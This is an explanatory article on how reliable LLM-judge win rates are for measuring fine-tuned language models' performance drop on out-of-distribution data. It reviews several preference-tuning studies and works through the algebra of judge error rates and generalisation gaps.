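# How reliable LLM-judge win rates are as a measure of model performance on out-of-distribution data

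## Judges, win rates and the generalisation gap

Fine-tuning means training a general-purpose language model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, such as summarising forum posts. Users will also give the model inputs unlike anything in that dataset, and researchers want to know how much worse its answers are on those inputs. They can count mistakes when a question has one right answer, but a summary or a piece of advice has no answer key. Since 2023, a common method for such tasks has been to ask a second language model to choose the better of two answers, one from the fine-tuned model and one from a fixed set. Researchers do this for sets of familiar and unfamiliar prompts, calculate how often the fine-tuned model wins on each, and treat the difference as its loss of performance.

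### What a judge receives and returns

The second model is the judge: a language model that someone has prompted or trained to say which of two answers is better, or to score a single answer. In the pairwise version it receives a prompt and two answers and returns a choice. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function,

$$f_{\text{pair}}: (i, r_m, r_n) \mapsto s, \quad s \in \{m, n\},$$

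where $i$ is the instruction and $r_m$ and $r_n$ are the two responses. In practice a few lines of English define the function. For a test of helpful advice, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5-nano a user's post, a Response A and a Response B, and asked for a single letter back. Their template for summaries describes a good summary as precise and concise, and tells the judge to give the ranking that most people would give.

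Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Karouzos and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a stricter method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They ran each comparison in both orders, counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and counted every other result as a tie.

The alternative is to show the judge one answer and ask for a score, say out of ten. This takes fewer judgements when there are many models to compare, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (six models make 15 pairs, twenty make 190). But according to Zheng and colleagues, single scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when experimenters change the judge. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that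 an answer scored 5 does not always beat one scored 4 when the judge sees them side by side, and that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Win rates need pairwise verdicts, which researchers either collect directly or derive by comparing two scores.

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare an answer with a reference text by counting shared words and phrases. A good summary that uses different words from the reference therefore scores badly, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) cites ROUGE's poor correlation with human preferences as a reason to use win rates for summaries. Human raters avoid this problem, but they are slow and expensive. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, add that human preferences are often noisy, and use GPT-4 as a "simulated human annotator"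 instead.

Many others have made the same choice. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of language-processing papers, found that work on long-form text grew from around 30% of papers to 50% in 2025, while the share of all papers with any human evaluation stayed near 20%. Half of the hand-annotated papers used LLM judges.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers test whether a judge can stand in for people by giving both the same items and comparing their verdicts. Agreement is the share of items on which two raters, human or model, give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two raters, one chosen at random from each type, agree on a randomly chosen question. The same calculation for two different people gives human–human agreement, the standard for assessing the judge.

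On MT-bench questions, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85% of the votes in which neither side declared a tie, and two experts agreed with each other on 81%. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it tends to side with the majority. Suppose each person independently takes the majority view nine times in ten. Two people then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always takes the majority view agrees with each of them 90% of the time. The treatment of ties matters more. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% between two experts, and the GPT-4 comparison rests on 1,343 votes instead of 859. Dropping ties thus removes about a third of the votes, presumably many of the hard ones. It also changes the rate of chance agreement, which is 50% with two possible verdicts and 33% with three.

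Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them picks each option, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance is large when both raters favour the same side on most items. If both pick the model's answer on 80% of items, they will agree on 68% of them even if each chooses those items at random. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, one annotator matched the judge on 80% of cooking questions, with a kappa of 0.30, while another matched it on 75%, with a kappa of 0.48. These figures imply chance agreement of about 71% for the first annotator and 52% for the second, so the second annotator's results are better evidence that judge and person were responding to the same thing,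 despite the lower raw agreement.

Neither measure shows whether a judge's disagreements with people favour one model. If a judge disagrees with people on 20% of items, its agreement rate is 80% whether it favours the tested model in all of those disagreements or in only half of them.

### The models under test

Most models in this literature start as base models, which have only learned to continue text, and then go through one or more stages of further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning trains it on comparisons, typically pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one.

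The older form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first trains a reward model, a network that learns to score preferred answers higher, and then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. PPO and GRPO are two algorithms for the second step; GRPO rates each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. Direct methods don't use a separate reward model. DPO applies a loss directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, ORPO combines imitation and preference training in one stage, and KTO needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on each answer.

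Best-of-N sampling leaves the SFT model unchanged. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Kirk and colleagues used N = 16, so each answer takes much more compute to produce. Finally, a developer who has prompts from a new domain but no human preferences for it can try pseudo-labelling, in which a stronger teacher model writes answers to those prompts and the smaller model trains on them.

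### From verdicts to a win rate

A test set consists of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with a reference $r_i$, a fixed answer that a person or another model wrote earlier. The tested model writes its own answer $y_i$. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers $y_i$ and 0 if it prefers $r_i$. The win rate is the average,

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i .$$

Here the judge chooses between the tested model's output and the reference $r_i$, whereas in some judging set-ups "reference" means an answer key shown to the judge. Replacing $r_i$ with a second tested model's output gives the head-to-head win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one tested model to the other.

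The average has a theoretical argument behind it. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write the quantity that it estimates as

$$W = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(y_0 \mid x)}\big[\,p(\ell = 1 \mid x, y_0, y)\,\big].$$

The win rate is the probability that the rater prefers the tested model's output $y$ to an opposing answer $y_0$ (label $\ell = 1$), averaged over draws of the prompt $x$ and both answers. According to the paper, any sensible evaluation based on preference data should rise when the rater's preference for the model's answer rises, and should weight each prompt and answer by how often it occurs. The paper proves that only a win rate meets both conditions, though one can still choose which increasing function to apply to the preference probabilities before averaging.

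In the formula, the experimenter chooses the prompts, the tested model and the opponent, but the judge determines the probability inside the brackets. When GPT-4 is the judge, the proof supports the win rate as a summary of GPT-4's preferences. The proof does not establish whether people share those preferences, which is an empirical question.

### The generalisation gap

Data are in-distribution (ID) for a fine-tuned model when they come from the same kind of source as its fine-tuning set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different kind. Some papers speak of the source and target domains. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two win rates:

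$$G = W_{\text{ID}} - W_{\text{OOD}} .$$

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, GPT-4 compared reference summaries with those of a DPO model that had learned to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the model's summary about 61% of the time on new Reddit posts and 36% of the time on news articles. The gap between these win rates is about 25 percentage points.

A gap of zero would mean no drop, and a negative gap, which does happen, would mean the model beat its references more often on the unfamiliar material. With only 100 prompts in each set, the 24-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way from the random choice of prompts alone.

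Head-to-head win rates are a second way to assess generalisation. Kirk and colleagues compare two models on the ID set and again on the OOD set. If a model's win rate is higher on the OOD set than on the ID set, they treat it as the one that generalises better.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Whether data counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the fine-tuning set, and the shift between the two can be large or small. For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For general instructions, one of their OOD sets consists of prompts that each request several steps, often with each step building on the last. Karouzos and colleagues include a smaller shift, from a Reddit forum for questions to engineers to one for questions to cooks. The question-and-answer format stays the same, but the subject and the expected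 style of expertise change.

Other papers use "OOD" more loosely. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) counts four public benchmarks as OOD because none of them was in the training data, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats MT-Bench similarly. A benchmark that was not in the training data can still closely resemble it, so a small drop on such a test is weaker evidence of robustness than a small drop from Reddit to news.

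Text can be OOD even if the model has seen similar text before. The base model that Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned had learned from a large body of web text, which surely included news. Their Reddit-to-news test measures whether a skill learned by fine-tuning on one kind of text carries over to another.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompt shift, where the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts, from response shift, where the prompts are of the same kind but the answers come from a different source, such as another model. They study reward models, which, like judges, read a prompt and rate answers to it. For prompt shift, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on comparisons of news summaries. For response shift, they kept the prompts of an existing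 dataset and had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers.

The distinction matters for judges because the usual OOD test combines the two. When the test moves from Reddit to news, the judge has to read articles instead of posts. It also has to compare a new kind of answer, because the tested model is working outside its training data and different writers produced the references. Response shift can also occur on the ID set. An SFT model and a DPO model may answer the same Reddit post in quite different styles, and a judge may handle one style well and the other badly.

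### Whose drop does the gap measure?

The generalisation gap is meant to measure how much worse people would find the model on new data. It does so only if the judge's verdicts match people's equally well on both test sets. The ID and OOD labels don't guarantee this, because they are defined relative to the tested model's fine-tuning set. The judge's own training data is usually undisclosed, and it might judge news articles more or less accurately than Reddit posts.

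Suppose the judge prefers the model's summary on 60 of the 100 Reddit posts and 36 of the 100 news articles, a drop of 24 points. If people would also have preferred it on 60 of the posts, but on 46 of the articles, then the drop in human preference is 14 points and the other 10 come from the judge. If people would have preferred it on only 26 of the articles, the judge has hidden 10 points of a 34-point drop. The researcher sees 60% and 36% in both cases. The central question about these measurements is how much of such a difference comes from the tested model and how much from the judge.

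## Studies that measure the drop with a judge

The 25-point drop for DPO on news articles comes from a short experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the 2023 paper that introduced the method. The experiment tested whether a DPO model would handle new material as well as a PPO model. PPO had a possible advantage because the model also summarises Reddit posts without human labels during training, so it trains on more prompts.

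### DPO and PPO on news articles

Both models started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Both were then trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had collected for an earlier project. The references were the human-written summaries that came with each dataset. The researchers gave GPT-4 the two summaries in random order, and it wrote one sentence comparing them and named the better one. For the news test, they changed only "forum post" to "news article" in the instructions.

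They also kept the sampling temperatures that had worked best on Reddit. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word.

| Model | Reddit, best temperature | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

At temperature 0, PPO lost 31 points, more than DPO did, so DPO's lead grew from 4 points on Reddit to 10 on news. But changing the temperature moved DPO's news result by 5 points, more than its lead on Reddit. The paper calls the result "initial evidence" that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, and one pair of models on one shift doesn't support much more than that. The news test also left out the SFT model that both started from, so it can't show whether preference tuning helped or hurt the model's ability to generalise to news.

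### SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues made that comparison later in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. For summarization, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They used the same reward model for RLHF with PPO and for best-of-16 sampling, so a difference between the two methods should come from how each uses the reward model. They chose learning rates using only Reddit data, as a developer without OOD data would have to.

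For instruction following they took finished SFT and RLHF models, also based on LLaMA-7B, from a project called AlpacaFarm. They had three test sets:

- The ID set consists of new instructions that they generated in the same way as AlpacaFarm's training instructions.
- AlpacaEval, the first OOD set, collects instructions from several public datasets.
- Sequential Instructions, the second OOD set, is the one with multi-step prompts, such as a request for a history of the Cold War, an explanation of its outcome and a discussion of its significance.

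An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the references for all three. The SFT model had been trained to imitate text-davinci-003's answers, so the test compared it with the model it had learned from. GPT-4 was the judge for both tasks.

On both Reddit and news summaries, best-of-16 had the highest win rate, followed by RLHF and then SFT. Every method did worse on news, by fairly similar amounts. The drops on AlpacaEval were also about equal, although RLHF and best-of-16 had a small advantage in a head-to-head comparison. RLHF held up much better than SFT only on Sequential Instructions.

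Kirk and colleagues also tried to explain why SFT and best-of-16 lost the same amount on news. Best-of-16 can get worse because the SFT model writes worse candidates or because the reward model picks worse ones. The reward model agreed with human choices on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. People also agree with each other less often on the news set, so the reward model may be almost as good at picking summaries there. If both parts had become worse, best-of-16 should have lost more than SFT. The researchers conclude that the whole drop comes from the SFT model's writing. This is reasonable, but it depends on GPT-4's two win rates being accurate. A judge that was harsher on all model-written news summaries would also produce equal drops for the two methods.

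According to the paper's abstract, RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly for larger shifts. In the slides for the conference talk, *Understanding the Effects RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, SFT likewise has a larger generalisation gap. According to the discussion section, however, RLHF generalised better only on the hardest instruction shift, and about the same or slightly worse on the easier ones. These accounts differ partly because "generalises better" can mean either performing better on OOD data or losing less performance when moving to it. RLHF beat SFT on every OOD set, so it was the better model to use there, but its *drop* was clearly smaller on only one of the three.

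### Six training methods and two base models

Karouzos and colleagues posted a much larger comparison in January 2026. They trained two base models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They compared SFT alone with five preference objectives: DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. There were three tests, each with one direction of transfer:

| Task | Source (ID) | Target (OOD) | Reference | Scorer |
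| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | Reddit posts | CNN/Daily Mail articles | Human-written summary | GPT-5-nano |
| Question answering | AskEngineers | AskCulinary | The answer people had preferred | GPT-5-nano |
| Safety | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm | None | OpenAI's moderation classifier |

They also varied the training data. In the "source-only" setting, the SFT and preference stages both use source data, as in the two earlier studies. Other settings add target data, either in the SFT stage alone or, with pseudo-labelling, in both stages.

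For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, source-only training gave these win rates:

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as a difference between offline and online methods, with offline methods specialising too much in Reddit. DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which train on a fixed set of comparisons. Each step reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred Reddit summaries from the rejected ones. GRPO and PPO are online methods, which train the model on answers it has just written, so the training examples change as the model does. A penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point.

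DPO, GRPO and PPO finished within 1.6 points of each other on news, and each was at least 22 points above the SFT model. They differ more on Reddit, where DPO's win rate is more than twice PPO's. DPO has a large gap between Reddit and news because it improved by 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news. On these numbers, someone who only wanted to summarise news articles would have little reason to prefer GRPO to DPO.

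Training with PPO made the model worse at the task it was trained on, so PPO's negative gap isn't a success either. The SFT model won on 59.57% of Reddit posts before PPO and on 44.30% afterwards. The paper attributes this partly to forgetting and to PPO's known instability in training, and warns against reading the negative gap as a general skill at summarising.

With source-only training on OLMo-3-7B, the win rate fell by about 4 points for SFT, 6.5 for PPO and 8.3 for GRPO, while DPO's two win rates were within about a point of each other. On Llama, DPO had one of the largest gaps, and GRPO's gap was less than half as large as on OLMo. DPO did produce large gaps on OLMo when the SFT stage included news. With a mixture of Reddit and news in that stage, it won on 87.78% of Reddit posts and 66.90% of articles, a gap of 20.88 points. Its win rate on news was still far above the roughly 42%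 that the source-only PPO and GRPO models reached, and a researcher who picked the model with the smallest gap would have picked a much worse summariser.

### Adding data from the new domain

The training data mattered more than the objective. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding news articles and their reference summaries to the SFT stage raised the news win rate from 36.07% to 57.31% and cut the gap to 4.25 points, without any preference tuning. Pseudo-labelling, in which a much larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three answers for each news article, raised the win rate further, to 83.37%. The training pairs in the preference stage had the teacher's answer as the better one and the dataset's original summary as the worse one.

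A control experiment tested whether the improvement came from the teacher writing better summaries in general or from the student seeing examples from the news domain. When the teacher summarized Reddit posts instead, the SFT student scored 44.15% on news, 8 points more than with the original Reddit summaries but 39 points less than with the teacher's news summaries. The teacher's Reddit summaries therefore helped a little, but they did not close the gap, which was 28.26 points, slightly larger than before. The SFT student still scored 83.68% with a tenth of the synthetic news summaries, so the amount of data hardly mattered.

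It is less clear how much better people would find these summaries. The researchers checked 200 synthetic pairs for each of the two judged tasks with GPT-5-nano, the same judge that produced the final win rates. It preferred the teacher's answer to the original in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. Pseudo-labelling therefore teaches the student to imitate answers that this judge almost always prefers to the originals. A high win rate shows that the imitation worked, whether or not people would agree with the judge. The students also picked up the teacher's stock phrases, which the judge did not penalise.

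### Question answering and safety

The gaps on the shift from engineering to cooking questions were often negative, and most were within about 8 points of zero, whereas those on summaries reached 47 points. PPO and GRPO models based on Llama scored around 6 to 8 points higher on cooking questions than on the engineering questions they had trained on. Pseudo-labelling again gave Llama its highest scores on cooking questions, 72% to 76%, compared with about 60% for the other settings.

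Karouzos and colleagues suggest that helpfulness carries over between subjects more easily than summary style does. Another explanation they offer is that the judge failed to detect when a model answered a cooking question in a style written for engineers. A second judge, told to look for this, gave the source-only models somewhat lower scores.

The safety test instead scores a model by the share of its responses that the moderation classifier does not flag as unsafe. No judge chooses between responses, and there are no reference answers that could differ between domains. But the score is a narrower measure, because a model that replied to a dangerous request with irrelevant text would pass.

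Without pseudo-labelling, safety training on cybercrime did little for requests about violence. Llama with GRPO scored 43.90% on cybercrime (the source) and 39.50% on violence (the target), only slightly better than the untuned model. With pseudo-labelling, the same method scored 99.80% and 95.60%. One exception among the models trained without synthetic data was OLMo with KTO and no SFT stage, which scored 74.52% on the source and 76.49% on the target. DPO on OLMo, also without SFT, reached only 55.20% and 58.12%. Adding DPO to an OLMo model already trained with pseudo-labelled SFT lowered its target score from 95.64% to 63.14%, while adding KTO or ORPO caused no similar drop.

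### Why the Reddit-to-news results disagree

Kirk and colleagues found similar gaps across methods on the shift from Reddit to news. Karouzos and colleagues found gaps from −15 to 32 points on what looks like the same shift. Both used the human-written summaries from the two datasets as references, and both gave the judge almost the same instructions. Much else changed:

| | Kirk and colleagues | Karouzos and colleagues |
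| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-5-nano |
| Base models | LLaMA-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B |
| What training updates | The last 20% of the model's layers | Small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) |
| Methods | SFT, best-of-16, PPO | SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO, GRPO |

The two studies conflict on SFT and PPO, the only methods both tested. The gaps for these methods were close together in the first study but 39 points apart for Llama-3.1-8B in the second. The large positive gaps for DPO and KTO don't contradict Kirk and colleagues, who didn't test those methods.

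For OLMo-3-7B, though, the second study's gaps were 4.05 points for SFT and 6.51 for PPO. This difference of about 2.5 points fits the earlier finding well. The judge, test sets and references were the same for both base models, and the training settings differed only slightly. So changing the base model, along with random variation between training runs, was enough to turn similar gaps into very different ones. The two studies could have disagreed just as much if both had used GPT-4.

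The judge could still have caused the difference. GPT-5-nano may have reacted to some feature of the Llama PPO model's summaries that GPT-4 or a person would have ignored, and that OLMo's summaries may have lacked. The published win rates can't show whether this happened, because no one changed the judge while keeping the summaries fixed. An inexpensive test would be to have both judges evaluate the saved outputs of both studies. If the 39-point difference remained under GPT-4, it would have to come from the models. Human ratings of a few hundred summaries from each domain would be better still, since the two judges might make the same mistake.

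Small training choices can also change the win rate a lot. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on news summaries and then on Reddit summaries, and it won on 56.40% of news articles. When they reversed the order, it won on only 35.22%, even though the training data was the same and the model had trained on news more recently. Since the order of two training stages changed the win rate by about 21 points, two research groups with different training code are unlikely to agree closely on the gap for any one method.

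*Direct Preference Optimization* is closer to the first study on this point. Both of its models did much worse on news, which makes PPO's rise on news in the Llama experiment the exception. All of these models have only six to eight billion parameters, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

A win rate combines all the judge's criteria into one choice. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) instead asked a judge about one quality at a time. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, and included SFT and best-of-16 for comparison. Llama-3.1-70B compared each answer with a reference for factuality, conciseness and harmlessness. For harmful requests, it also judged "proactivity", meaning whether a refusal came with useful and ethical alternatives. They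 measured the diversity of the answers with standard formulas.

Their main score is a win–tie rate,

$$\text{WTR} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q(z_t \mid x) \ge Q(z_g \mid x)\}\big],$$

where $Q$ is the judge's rating, $z_t$ the tested model's answer and $z_g$ the reference. A tie counts as a success. If a model is better than the reference on 30 prompts out of 100, equal on 40 and worse on 30, its win–tie rate is 70%, while a method that split ties evenly would give it 50%. The size of a gap in win–tie rates therefore isn't comparable with that of a gap in ordinary win rates.

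On factuality, all methods scored about the same on the in-distribution instructions, while DPO and KTO held up best on the out-of-distribution ones and SFT held up worst. On safety, PPO and DPO led, and ORPO's performance fell sharply on new data. Janiak and colleagues point out that higher win rates in earlier work might reflect better style or brevity as much as better factuality. Their results partly support this concern, because no method came first on every quality, and a judge that gave more weight to conciseness than to factuality could rank the same models differently. Their judge agreed with human annotators on 98% of safety items but only 63% of conciseness items.

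In the safety results, the ID references came from an existing dataset, while Llama-3.1-70B, which also served as the judge, drafted the OOD references and people then corrected them. The references for one of the two OOD sets were unusually detailed and helpful, so ORPO's drop may reflect stronger references as well as unfamiliar requests.

The study also affects how to interpret Kirk and colleagues' results, because it used the same AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions sets. Janiak and colleagues measured how similar each set's prompts were to the training prompts, using a model that turns sentences into numerical vectors, and found that AlpacaEval was less similar. Sequential Instructions differed from the training prompts more in difficulty than in wording. RLHF may therefore have held up better on Sequential Instructions because its model coped better with harder requests, which would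 not necessarily help with material that was merely unfamiliar.

### Out-of-distribution scores without a gap

Some papers test on OOD data but report no ID figure from the same judge. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) proposed DRDO, which trains a model on a reward model's scores and human preferences at once. They used it to train Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on Reddit summaries. GPT-4o then compared the model's summaries of 1,000 news articles with those of a DPO model, using the human-written summaries as a guide. The DRDO model won about 81% of the comparisons.

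Nath and colleagues take this as evidence that DRDO is robust to OOD material. The result shows that GPT-4o preferred DRDO's news summaries to DPO's. But if DRDO would also have won 81% of the time on Reddit posts, it is the better model by this judge's standards, and its advantage has nothing to do with the shift to news. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Against the human-written summaries, DRDO won on about 47% of articles and DPO on about 41%, a much smaller difference.

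In a supplementary experiment, Kirk and colleagues made three separate splits of the Reddit data itself, by post length, by sentiment, and by whether the post came from a relationships forum. For each split, they trained on one part and treated the rest as OOD. They tested OPT models in five sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and scored the summaries with a reward model. The reward model was trained on human comparisons from the whole dataset, including both parts of each split, so a drop in score is more likely to be due to the tested model than in the other studies. The SFT models lost almost nothing on the sentiment and relationship splits and more on the length split, where they had trained on short posts and had to summarise long ones. The shifts are mild, however, because every test item is still a Reddit post.

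## How judge errors distort a win rate and a gap

A judge lowers the win rate when it chooses the reference but people prefer the model's output, and raises it when it chooses the model's output but people prefer the reference. Agreement counts both errors together. Measuring their rates separately shows how far a win rate is from the one people would give, and how much of a generalisation gap could come from the judge.

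### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that the judge prefers the model's output when people do. Specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that the judge prefers the reference when people do. Both terms come from medical testing, where a sensitive test is positive for most people who have a disease and a specific test is negative for most people who don't.

These definitions treat human preference as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people agree about every item or that a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, settles their disagreements. With only one annotator per item, some of that person's mistakes will look like judge errors. The definitions also assume two possible verdicts. If ties count as a third, researchers need a table with the probability of each judge verdict for each human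 verdict.

### From the human win rate to the judge's win rate

Let $\theta$ be the human win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer the model's output. On those prompts the judge also chooses the model with probability $q_1$. On the remaining $1-\theta$, people prefer the reference, and the judge chooses the model by mistake with probability $1-q_0$. The judge's expected win rate is therefore

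$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives the equation of a straight line:

$$p = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta.$$

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to relate the share of people who test positive to the share who are ill. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the human win rate of one response over another as an example of $\theta$.

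The factor $q_0+q_1-1$, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that tends to choose the wrong answer. The other term, $1-q_0$, is the win rate the judge would give a model whose output people never prefer. If $J$ is positive, the judge's win rate always lies between $1-q_0$ and $q_1$.

Lee and colleagues use a judge with $q_0 = 0.7$ and $q_1 = 0.9$ as their main example. For this judge, $p = 0.6\,\theta + 0.3$:

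| Human win rate | Judge's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 36% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge overstates low win rates because there are many human losses it can mistake for wins, and understates high ones because there are many human wins it can miss. The two errors cancel at a human win rate of $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, which is 75% here. At a human win rate of 40%, the errors make a model that usually loses to the reference appear to beat it slightly.

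Published win rates can rule out some error rates. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summary to the reference on 26% of news articles. Apart from sampling error, GPT-4 can have wrongly preferred the model's summary on at most 26% of the articles where people would have preferred the reference, so its specificity there was at least 74%. The example judge, with a specificity of 70%, would have reported a win rate of at least 30%.

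### The formula for the gap

Suppose the judge has error rates $q_0$ and $q_1$ on the ID set and $q_0'$ and $q_1'$ on the OOD set, with $J' = q_0'+q_1'-1$. Applying the win-rate formula to each set and subtracting gives the gap that the judge reports:

$$G_{\text{judge}} = J(\theta_{\text{ID}}-\theta_{\text{OOD}}) + (J-J')\,\theta_{\text{OOD}} + (q_0'-q_0).$$

The first term is the human gap multiplied by $J$, which usually shrinks the gap. The second is the effect of a change in $J$, which measures how well the judge separates better answers from worse ones. If $J$ is lower on the OOD set, this term widens the apparent gap. The third is the change in undeserved wins. A judge with higher specificity on the OOD set gives fewer of them there, which lowers the OOD win rate and widens the apparent gap.

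Specificity appears in both of the last two terms. Together they equal

$$(q_1-q_1')\,\theta_{\text{OOD}} + (q_0'-q_0)(1-\theta_{\text{OOD}}),$$

which gives each error rate its own term, weighted by the share of OOD prompts it applies to. If people prefer the model on 40% of OOD prompts, a loss of one point of sensitivity adds 0.4 points to the gap, and a loss of one point of specificity removes 0.6.

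Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives an equivalent formula for two versions of a product, such as a support chatbot before and after a change. The formula here uses the same algebra, with two test sets in place of the two versions. The three cases below illustrate it with invented numbers.

### Three cases

In each case the judge has $q_0 = 0.7$ and $q_1 = 0.9$ on the ID set.

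| Case | OOD error rates | Human win rates, ID and OOD | Judge's win rates, ID and OOD | Human gap | Judge's gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | $q_0'=0.7$, $q_1'=0.9$ | 60%, 40% | 66%, 54% | 20 | 12 |
| (b) | $q_0'=0.6$, $q_1'=0.9$ | 60%, 40% | 66%, 60% | 20 | 6 |
| (c) | $q_0'=0.9$, $q_1'=0.6$ | 50%, 50% | 60%, 35% | 0 | 25 |

In case (a), the error rates stay constant and the measured drop is $0.6 \times 20 = 12$ points. In case (b), the judge errs in the model's favor more often on unfamiliar material. Its specificity falls by 10 points on the 60% of OOD prompts that the model should lose, which reduces the measured drop by another 6 points, to 6 points.

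In case (c), the model is equally good on the ID and OOD sets, but its measured win rate falls from 60% to 35%. On the OOD set, the judge misses more of the model's wins, which adds $0.3 \times 50 = 15$ points to the gap, and counts fewer of its losses as wins, which adds $0.2 \times 50 = 10$. A researcher might conclude from this drop that fine-tuning had failed to generalise.

In case (c), the judge's agreement with people falls only slightly, from 80% on the ID set to 75% on the OOD set. If the OOD sensitivity were 0.7 instead of 0.6, agreement would be 80% on both sets, but the judge's errors would still produce a false drop of 20 points. Similar agreement in both domains is therefore weak evidence that a gap is accurate.

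Higher agreement isn't always better either. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges that looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. One judge was right on 90% and had a $J$ of 0.49, while the other was right on 85% but had a $J$ of 0.61, so the second would preserve more of any difference between two models. In a win rate, the labels can also be unbalanced, because one answer always comes from the tested model and people may prefer it on far more or far fewer than half of the prompts. Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable for pairwise comparisons because the labels are balanced, which makes sense only when neither answer has a fixed role.

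### What stays in order when error rates are constant

Constant error rates multiply every gap by $J$, so the larger of two gaps stays larger as long as $J$ is positive. With the example judge, human gaps of 30 and 20 points shrink to 18 and 12. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes a related distinction between constant bias in judges' scores, which shifts every group by the same amount and cancels in a comparison, and differential bias, which affects one group more than another and does not cancel. With yes-or-no verdicts, constant error rates cancel only partly, because subtracting one win rate from another removes the undeserved wins in $1-q_0$ but not the multiplication by $J$.

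If the error rates change with the domain but are the same for every tested model, the judge still ranks the models correctly on average within each test set, but it may rank their gaps incorrectly. With the error rates from case (b), suppose one model's human win rate falls from 80% to 62% and another's from 50% to 30%. The judge would report drops of 7 and 5 points instead of 18 and 20, so the model with the smaller human gap would appear to have the larger one.

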